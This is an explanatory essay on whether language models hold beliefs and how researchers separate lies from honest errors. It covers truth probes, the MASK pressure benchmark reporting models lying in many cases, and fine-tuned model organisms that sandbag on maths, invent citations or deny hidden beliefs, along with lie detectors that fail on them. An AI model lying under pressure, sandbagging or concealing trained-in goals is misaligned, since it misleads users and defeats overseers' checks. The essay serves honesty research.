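| A less human-centred theory (Cappelen and Dever) | The chatbot, if their prediction is right | The chatbot, if the theory also allows it beliefs |

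## Experiments on whether models believe what they say

Honest error and lying both require a speaker with beliefs, so it matters whether a chatbot that outputs "Moundou is the capital of Chad" has any. Economists can find out what people believe, but their methods usually involve money. An experimenter can ask a woman for the probability $x$ that Moundou is the capital, and promise her $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is and $1-x^2$ dollars if it isn't. She expects to earn the most by stating the probability she really holds.

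In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it's unclear whether a model would care about money. But with a model, unlike a person, researchers can record every number the network computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers, and run it again from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network, although they accept that many theories of belief don't require any particular internal state.

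### Four criteria for a belief

The question, as they put it, is whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to work out what to output. They propose four criteria for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives the same verdict on a sentence and its rewordings, gives the opposite verdict on the negation, and extends to compound sentences.
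- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and medicines.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing text, in the way that someone relies on a belief.

A representation can meet one of these and fail another. Suppose a user asks for a story set in an invented Chad whose capital is Moundou, and the network keeps track of what is true in the story. Its representation could be coherent but inaccurate about the real Chad. A representation can also be accurate without affecting anything, like a thermometer that shows the right temperature in a house where the heating runs on a timer.

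The accuracy criterion applies only to easy questions, so it leaves room for honest error on harder ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, on which anyone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right. The interpreter starts with easy questions, such as whether it is raining, rather than hard ones about monetary policy. Once she can read the speakers' beliefs, she can discover that some are false. The criterion would still misjudge a model trained on systematically misleading text, whose beliefs might be reasonable but nearly all false. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness might be the better standard in philosophy, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test.

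The uniformity requirement is for the researchers' benefit. A model that tracked the truth in a different way for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them off for a new subject.

### Reading and changing activations

The numbers a network computes while processing a text are its activations. To train a probe, researchers collect sentences that they have labelled true or false and run each one through the model. They record the vector of activations, $h$, at some layer, often at the last token. They then fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the vector alone, and test it on sentences they held back. A linear probe computes

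$$g(h) = h \cdot \theta + \beta$$

and classifies the sentence as true if the result is positive. The vector $\theta$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $\beta$ is a constant. One simple choice for $\theta$ is the average activation vector for true sentences minus the average for false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a method for telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

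A successful probe shows that the activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Philosophy of AI*, 2026) illustrates the difference with Othello-GPT. The model's developers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could then identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probes might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from it, so the model may not have represented the board at all.

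The researchers ruled this out by editing the activations that seemed to represent a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT picks its moves partly with a collection of rules of thumb, but the edits remain good evidence that it uses a representation of the board.

Intervening on beliefs is harder, because it is less clear what should change as a result. People who want to inform and people who want to mislead both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

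### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes classified new sentences very accurately. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve, even though they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had been accurate without being coherent, so they hadn't found a representation of truth in general.

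Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find a model's beliefs without using labels that say which statements are true. Their method searches the activations for something that behaves consistently across a statement and its opposite, as beliefs should. Researchers can test for this consistency without knowing the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that consistency alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because many other things are consistent too, including what most Westerners believe and what is true in a particular story.

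Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for representations that held up better across such changes. In some cases the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings, which is weak evidence against uniformity. They also tested for use by asking a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, altering the activations that supposedly encoded its truth, and measuring the effect on the probabilities of the two answers. This is the right kind of experiment, but as Herrmann and Levinstein say, nobody yet has tests of use that cover a wide range of tasks.

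### True, false and neither

The early probes had to classify every sentence as true or false, even one about a place the model had never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third category. They count a statement $\phi$ as true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches some threshold, as false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ does, and as neither if both fall short, where $K$ is the information the model retained from training.

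The researchers built three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Each contains true and false statements in positive and negated forms, as well as statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 that are neither.

Their method also drops the assumption that the last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the statement isn't true or false until the word "Latvia", so the method uses the activations for every token and identifies the informative ones. It trains separate probes to detect true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, then combines their outputs into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these into a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed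 frequency, such as nine times in ten. If the set for a sentence contains both "true" and "neither", the method can't determine which applies.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 openly available models. They report that common probes didn't find a direction that reliably carried over to other data, and that in some settings the probes did worse than asking the model. The models also didn't encode truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one line, and they had a distinct signal for "neither true nor false".

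If this last result holds up, a chatbot that gives a birthday for an obscure person while its internal state is "neither" resembles the guest who bluffs about Chad's capital without having any view. It would be neither sincerely wrong nor lying, at least on the traditional definition.

The probe might be responding to the strangeness of invented names like "Staakess" instead of a lack of support for the statement, and a test that uses only invented names can't distinguish the two. A better test would add ordinary sentences about things nobody could have learned, such as whether the till in N'Djamena held an even number of coins. That sentence is either true or false, so "neither" would describe only the model's information about it.

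### Whose truth a probe finds

Training a truth probe usually requires people who already know which sentences are true. A defender of the evaluator-relative view might therefore say that the signal the probe finds is only the labellers' own knowledge reflected in the network.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a version of this problem themselves. We label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false because we can look at a map, but we don't know how the model classifies it, or whether Bissau appeared in its training data. A probe trained on our labels may capture how we sort sentences rather than what the model has learned.

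But labels can't put information into a network. If the labellers had tossed a coin for each label, the probe would do no better than chance on new sentences, because nothing in the activations would match the labels. Human labels can calibrate a probe in the way that the known temperatures of melting ice and boiling water calibrate a thermometer. The finished thermometer can measure temperatures that nobody knew, and it doesn't measure its maker's opinions.

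Labels can't show which property the probe has found. Researchers can label only settled questions with confidence, and on those the true answer is also easy to verify online and is what most educated people think. So the objection is wrong about where the signal comes from, but it is right that a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the signal is the model's belief.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need cases where the candidates diverge:

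- Mistakes by the model. Suppose misleading text in training has led a model to answer a question wrongly, however anyone phrases it. A probe that classifies the wrong answer as true is following the model's apparent view, not the labellers'. If it classifies the answer as false, the model may hold information that it doesn't act on, or the probe may have found something else.
- Interventions. If the direction only reflects how people sort sentences, pushing activations along it shouldn't change the model's answers in any sensible way. If the model starts to treat Moundou as the capital when a user asks where to find Chad's ministries, it was using the representation.
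- Role-play. A model playing a conspiracy theorist produces falsehoods that are true according to the character, so the labellers, the model and the character may all have different views.
- Planted beliefs. If researchers have trained a model to hold a particular belief, they can label sentences by what it believes instead of by the facts.

Current probes do badly on the role-play and planted-belief tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, and ran eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that every detector based on activations did much worse on 13 models with trained-in hidden beliefs than on models told to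 lie. These probes detect something in the model, but researchers haven't shown that it is what the model believes.

### Beliefs inferred without an answer key

Researchers can avoid using labels by testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, the probability she states, her decision whether to order a test, and how she would bet should all reflect that opinion. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests for this consistency in nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

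The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a Werewolf game transcript from one player's position and judges whether another player is the werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

For each case the model answered 16 separate prompts, giving one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale and 13 decisions. Twelve of the decisions were the same choices framed in three ways. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above one in three, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Anyone maximising expected value would act on the same cases in all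 three.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, they assume

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In words, a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. The constant $\alpha_j$ sets how much belief the model needs before it acts, and $\beta_j$ sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. After fitting these numbers on one set of cases, they took new cases, inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They didn't need to know who the werewolf was to do any of this.

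For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, using a way of asking the question that they had also left out of the fitting. For these models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

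Weaker models were noisier and more sensitive to wording. When the prompt described the action as a bet, they often needed a higher degree of belief before acting. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but don't consistently convert them into probabilities and decisions.

This is the best evidence so far that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do, at least for one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything. A hospital's risk calculator might also pass the test on kidney disease, since a single score determines everything it recommends. But the calculator couldn't play Werewolf, and the result is interesting because the models succeed across domains.

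The method is less useful for telling whether a model is sincere, because it infers the model's beliefs from the model's own answers. A model that lied consistently about a sick patient, always answering as if the patient were well, would appear to believe that the patient was well.

Beliefs may also belong to a single run of a model rather than to the network. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several reasoning traces about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each trace. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the traces. If one trace ends with the answer Moundou and another with N'Djamena, the same network might make an honest error in one conversation and get the answer right in the next.

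### Desires, intentions and the sceptics

On the traditional definition, lying also requires an intention to deceive. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have a folk psychology, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but consider the rest of the question open.

Goldstein and Levinstein spend much of their article answering sceptics. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a super-intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. They argue that when one islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus can't know what she is talking about, because it has only encountered the form of language. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about the octopus, but they reply that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produces the text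 it receives, much as scientists do about things too small to see.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue against the view that models are "stochastic parrots" that only predict words, on the grounds that representing the world may be a good way to predict them. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point by analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproducing and not for finding the truth, though people still find some truths. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a small network can go beyond memorising, which is all that other sceptics say models do with their training text. As the network learned a kind of clock arithmetic, it first memorised the examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. It only later developed a general method that worked on both.

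A stronger objection, from Murray Shanahan and others, is that small changes in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. If an output depends so heavily on wording, it is hard to attribute it to something with a stable view and a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat, and suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's finding about reasoning traces fits this suggestion well. Their strongest models were also consistent across wordings, which makes the objection less pressing than it was for earlier systems.

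Their other suggestion is that a model's beliefs may be stable even though its outputs aren't, in which case the instability is evidence of lying. This is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any inconsistency, so it needs to be supported by independent evidence of what the model believes. The probes don't yet provide that evidence.

Evidence for desires and intentions comes mainly from agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as code editors. They break a goal into parts, write a plan, follow it and revise it when a test fails, which is natural to describe in terms of intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein note, however, that the goal comes from the user's prompt and that an agent typically starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that training for good behaviour produces only shallow tendencies, which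 depend on the prompt, and not real deliberation about what to do.

### The gate is closed, but I don't believe that

If models have beliefs, we can also ask whether they grasp the link between believing something and asserting it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though both halves may be true. A common explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and then she denies that she does. Reading the same words aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because the reader isn't vouching for them.

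Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise that it is odd to assert something while denying that you believe it. They took 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and wrote three versions of each: a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a coherent one ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They then told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from three families, each of which they ran with and without a reasoning trace.

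Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often, and the contradictions least often. People rank them the same way. Rewording the Moorean sentences without changing their meaning generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar phrase.

In the next test, a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and she says the Moorean sentence. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning and by 40 without. The classroom setting might have made any sentence seem more acceptable, so Zheng and colleagues tried two controls:

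| Robin's sentence | Change with reasoning | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half on her worksheet | +53 points | +40 points |
| Coherent | +6 points | +15 points |
| Moorean, but not on her worksheet ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 points | +10 points |

The large change occurs only when Robin reads out the part she doesn't believe. Most of the models therefore distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

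Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models get there by reasoning about the speaker. They described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say each of four things: the proposition, its negation, that she didn't know, or the Moorean sentence. Separately, they gave the model one of these utterances and had it rate how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow Bayes' rule:

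$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that the speaker says $u$ in situation $s$, $P(s)$ is how likely $s$ was beforehand, and $L(s \mid u)$ is how likely the listener thinks $s$ is after hearing $u$. If the speaker would never say $u$ in some situation, a listener who hears $u$ should rule that situation out.

The two norms differ when Robin's evidence and her belief conflict. Suppose inspections show that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks so frightening that she believes it isn't. Under the justification norm, she may say the Moorean sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", because her evidence supports the first half. Under the belief norm, she may say only that it isn't safe. Most of the models predicted that Robin would follow the belief norm. Nearly all of them predicted that she might say the skywalk wasn't safe, and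 most ruled out the Moorean sentence.

As listeners, the same models stopped applying that norm. When interpreting the Moorean sentence, many judged that Robin could well be in the skywalk situation, where they had just predicted that she would never say it. With reasoning switched on, the listeners accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own predictions ruled out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

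The reasoning traces suggest why. When the Moorean sentence appeared without context, the models stated a rule, often naming Moore's paradox, and rejected the sentence on that basis in 70% of the traces. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,741 traces and found none in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They also warn that a trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and that larger models may behave differently.

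Someone can know a rule without being bound by it, like a chess commentator who knows the rules but isn't playing. Williamson's norm also binds anyone who makes an assertion, whether or not they know the norm. So the study can't show that chatbots make assertions, and the mismatch between speaker and listener doesn't show that they can't.

The study also isn't about the models' own assertions. Zheng and colleagues use "a model's speaker" to mean its prediction of what Robin will say. A model could predict perfectly that Robin says only what she believes, and still output sentences that it doesn't believe itself. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to measure its belief about the gate separately, and then ask it whether the gate is closed.

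## Experiments that try to tell a model's lie from its honest error

Suppose a tour company's chatbot has instructions to sell a holiday in Chad's capital, and the holiday is in Moundou. A customer asks whether Moundou really is the capital, and the chatbot outputs that it is. Setting aside whether a chatbot can assert anything, this false output has at least five possible explanations:

- Lie: the model represents N'Djamena as the capital, and outputs Moundou because that helps the sale.
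- Honest error: it represents Moundou as the capital.
- Trained reflex: developers fine-tuned it on so many of the company's brochures that questions about Chad's capital trigger "Moundou", whatever else the model has stored.
- Played part: it is producing the lines of a character, an eager sales agent.
- Bullshit: it outputs whatever helps the sale, and it makes no difference which city is the capital.

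The sentence is the same whether the model is lying or mistaken, so researchers have to ask it more questions. They can repeat the question without the sales instructions, ask it in a different setting such as a geography quiz, or ask about something that depends on the answer, such as where to find Chad's ministries.

| Explanation | Asked again without pressure | Asked in another context | Asked about the ministries |
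|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | N'Djamena | N'Djamena, unless the same motive applies | N'Djamena, unless that would expose the lie |
| Honest error | Moundou | Moundou | Moundou |
| Trained reflex | Moundou, if the question resembles the training examples | N'Djamena, if the wording is different enough | Often N'Djamena, even right after the false answer |
| Played part | N'Djamena, once the scene is over | N'Djamena, outside the story | Moundou, within the story |
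| Bullshit | Whatever suits the new question | Whatever suits the new audience | No dependable link with the first answer |

An honest error is the easiest to recognise, because the model repeats it even when the reason to say something false is gone. Lying and role-play are hard to tell apart, since in both cases the model then returns to the truth. A guess can also look like a lie. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and if one of them had come from a prompt that pressured the model, the change of answer would have looked suspicious. Researchers can guard against this by asking the neutral question several times to see whether the answer changes without pressure.

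### The same question with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the first of these tests into a large experiment. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the benchmark, whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that people can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each fact, someone wrote a pressure prompt, a situation in which the truth is inconvenient. The test then has three steps:

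1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement, $S$.
2. Ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they give the model's belief, $B$.
3. Use another language model to work out which value of the fact each answer commits to, and have a program compare the values.

The model counts as honest if $S = B$ and as lying if $S \neq B$. It counts as accurate if $B = T$, where $T$ is the true value. Evasive answers and cases without a stable belief go in a separate category. A chatbot that gives Moundou as Chad's capital with or without pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. If it normally gives Moundou but answers N'Djamena under pressure, it is lying, even though its answer is true.

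Only the accuracy score needs an answer key. A program could detect this kind of lie by comparing $S$ with $B$, even for a question that nobody can answer. The people who wrote the pressure prompts did need to know the truth, because they had to push the model towards something false.

Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief with the intent that the hearer believe it. Their procedure doesn't measure intent, but they tried to build intent into the situations, for instance by asking for press statements and grant proposals that might mislead a real audience. They excluded silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and prompts that cite "new evidence", because such evidence might change the model's belief.

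In the original results, Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the models in the main comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. (Rank correlation runs from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, to 1, when the two match exactly.) Larger models tended to be more accurate but also to contradict themselves more under pressure, so ignorance can't explain the falsehoods.

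Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement was true. The model's replies agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or lying. This is what we would expect from a liar who no longer has a reason to lie. But the model could have given the same replies by checking its earlier statement against what it had stored about poverty rates, as it could with anyone else's statement.

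Some models also confess too readily. Cooney, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked Llama 3.3 70B about four bad habits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession is therefore weak evidence of a lie unless researchers know how often the model confesses falsely.

The neutral answers are better evidence, but as with Smolin and Wilder's method, a model that lied consistently would pass as honest. The scoring also adds some noise, since the automatic labels matched the researchers' hand labels for 150 examples only 86.4% of the time.

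A more philosophical worry is that a model may not decide to say the false thing any more than Bernard Williams's machine with the reversing switch does. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the *MASK* benchmark, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to contradict its beliefs, as do about half of those in the disinformation category. A model that complies with those prompts may just be following instructions. Falsehoods in response to the other prompts are better evidence that the model decides, because it wasn't directly asked for them.

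### What a score of 96% measures

Scores have risen a lot since the first tests. The leaderboard ranks models by how often they don't lie on a private set of 500 examples. Scores range from 42.40% to 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.33% when it writes a reasoning trace. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, reports 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

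A model can raise its MASK score without making any honest statements, because evasive answers and missing beliefs count as not lying. According to Scale Labs, these together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. Suppose a model is honest in 45 of 100 examples, lies in 25, and evades or has no stable belief in the other 30. Its score is 75%, but it is honest in only 64% of the 70 examples where its statement can be compared with a belief. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed a score calculated roughly this way. Ren and colleagues replied that an appendix to their paper reports a similar score, which excludes missing beliefs but still counts evasions.

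Neither choice is wrong. Someone who declines to answer hasn't lied, so a company measuring how often its chatbot lies shouldn't count evasions as lies. But the score doesn't measure how often a model states what it believes.

Two simple interventions helped two small, early Llama 2 models, but neither stopped them from lying. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training small additions to each network, so that its activations became more like those it has when told to be honest, raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The instruction's partial success fits lying, playing a part and bullshit about equally well, since an honest speaker, an honest character and a speaker who wants to please would all respond to it.

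### Models trained to say false things

MASK applies pressure through the prompt, but many researchers worry more about a model that acquired a hidden aim in training and conceals it. Nobody has a confirmed collection of such models, so researchers make their own by fine-tuning a model to behave in some way and deny it. They call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

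It is not obvious that these models lie. Cooney gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. If it still believes that the sky is blue, it is lying. But the training might have changed its belief, or taught it to give that answer to that question without any sense that the answer is false.

A detector that finds no lie in the second or third case is right, but an experimenter who assumed a lie would mark it wrong. The experimenter would also count a false alarm as correct, though the detector may have been responding to something else that fine-tuning had changed.

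Cooney surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. In three families, the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these teams had trained models to underperform on tests (sandbagging) and wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The evidence was strongest for a family trained to treat the user as a man, or as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Yet on new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the original model trained to treat the user as a woman assumed that the user was male 23% of the time.

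Cooney then built 13 new model organisms from two open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They cover seven hidden behaviours, including underperforming on maths questions in English, inventing citations about AI safety, and holding that the user is female. To make each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a hidden prompt and collected the model's reasoning traces and answers, which another model lightly edited. The researchers then discarded every example whose trace showed no clear sign of the belief, removed the hidden prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

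The finished models express the belief in their traces but deny it in their answers. When a user asks one of them to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it writes in its trace that the user is female and translates with "je suis allée", using the feminine ending. If the user asks directly whether it believes she is male or female, it writes in its trace that she is female and that the answer should deny this, then outputs that it has no information about her gender.

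The translation applies the test of consequences from the table. Nothing would lead a model with only a reflex to deny knowing the user's gender to choose the feminine ending. On new questions of this kind, the models trained on Qwen 3.5 assumed the intended gender 60% of the time on average, and those trained on Qwen 3.6 78% of the time. The models that sandbagged on maths carried the behaviour over even better, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of the new questions, some of which disguised the maths in words.

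These checks rule out a simple reflex for at least some of the models, though they can't guarantee that the belief was active in every denial. The researchers had also trained the models to write such traces, so a trace might not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Cooney acknowledges a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to catch the lie. Any collection of verified lies will therefore be biased towards lies that somebody can detect.

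### Detectors on prompted and trained lies

For comparison, Cooney also created about 5,000 examples of prompted answers, using trivia questions and 128 system prompts, half of which encouraged honesty and half lying. The experimenters kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. They ran these examples on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and tested four detectors:

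- The Apollo probe reads the model's activations while it answers.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads them at a later point, when the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether it lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks at the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The idea is that a model that has just lied will answer them in a slightly different way.
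- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning trace and the answer and grades how likely it is that the model lied.

The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. They diverged on the 13 model organisms, compared here with prompted lies by the same underlying Qwen models:

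| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the trace | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge leads partly because the researchers selected training examples in which the trace revealed the model's belief, and then gave the judge the trace. Its score shows that such lies are easy to catch when the model writes down what it believes, but not how well the judge would do when the trace doesn't reveal the belief.

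The two weakest detectors, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions, were still at or near chance when Cooney put the instructions about gender in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain their failure, and they seem unable to detect this kind of lie either way. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, so fine-tuning probably does explain its drop to 0.65.

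Part of the drop also comes from the detectors' thresholds, the scores above which they classify an answer as a lie. AUROC measures the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The Apollo probe's AUROC on the model organisms was 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. Its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary requests, and that threshold was wrong for these models. Resetting the threshold for each model would improve accuracy, but it requires examples of that model's lies.

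Faulty answer keys can also make honest answers look like lies. In one dataset, a model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous science and is labelled a liar if it answers correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly under a harmful one. Cooney had a second model check the answer key. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Both rates are high for an answer key. Where the key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, the first model may have changed its answer because it was unsure.

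Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence. The models in the study came from two closely related Qwen models and had learned to lie by imitating answers written under a prompt. Lies that arise another way during training could be easier or harder to detect.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) uses probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which it defines as statements that a model believes are false. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and a knowing falsehood can be true, like Pablo Ibbieta's statement about the cemetery. The probes could distinguish transcripts containing a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 99.7%. The paper also reports that they are highly effective in the setting where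 Cooney's probes were not.

On the same measure, Cooney's detectors other than the judge scored between 0.62 and 0.75, so the improvement is large. This suggests that the earlier failures were due more to the probes than to a lack of information inside the models. But the new probes may not be detecting lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept training as proof that a model holds a belief if the model could have done well in that training only by internalising the belief. Two models can deny the same hidden goal when only one of them has it, and a probe might tell them apart by recognising the goal. That would be very useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the model disbelieves its own denial.

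### Indifference to the truth

All these experiments assume that when a model outputs something false, it has a belief that the output either matches or contradicts. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject that assumption. They argue that designers build language models to produce convincing text, and that the models produce all their outputs, including the true ones, without concern for truth, which makes those outputs bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They also dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it.

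"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is produced without concern for truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, as when a student pads an essay to look as if she did the reading. The paper concludes that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, and that it may also produce hard bullshit if its function of imitating a human speaker counts as something like an intention.

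One objection to calling a model's output soft bullshit is that the term credits the model with attitudes. We call a salesman indifferent to the truth because he could have cared about it, but nobody calls a thermometer indifferent to the temperature. If a model can't care about anything, a word for people who fail to care is misleading. The reply is that soft bullshit requires only the absence of concern for the truth, and a system without attitudes has no such concern. This saves the thesis but makes it much less informative, because a random-number generator also lacks concern for the truth, and so does a well-made calculator, whose answers nobody would call bullshit.

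Another option is to define bullshit by the text alone, without reference to attitudes. The philosopher G. A. Cohen did this for a different kind of bullshit, which he found in bad academic writing. He called a text bullshit if it is unclear and nobody could make it clear. One sign is that adding or removing a "not" leaves the text just as plausible. Some chatbot prose fits this description, whatever went on inside the model. "Moundou is the capital of Chad" doesn't, because it is clear and adding a "not" would make it true. We can therefore apply Cohen's account to models without answering questions about their minds, but it leaves out the confident falsehoods that the dispute is about.

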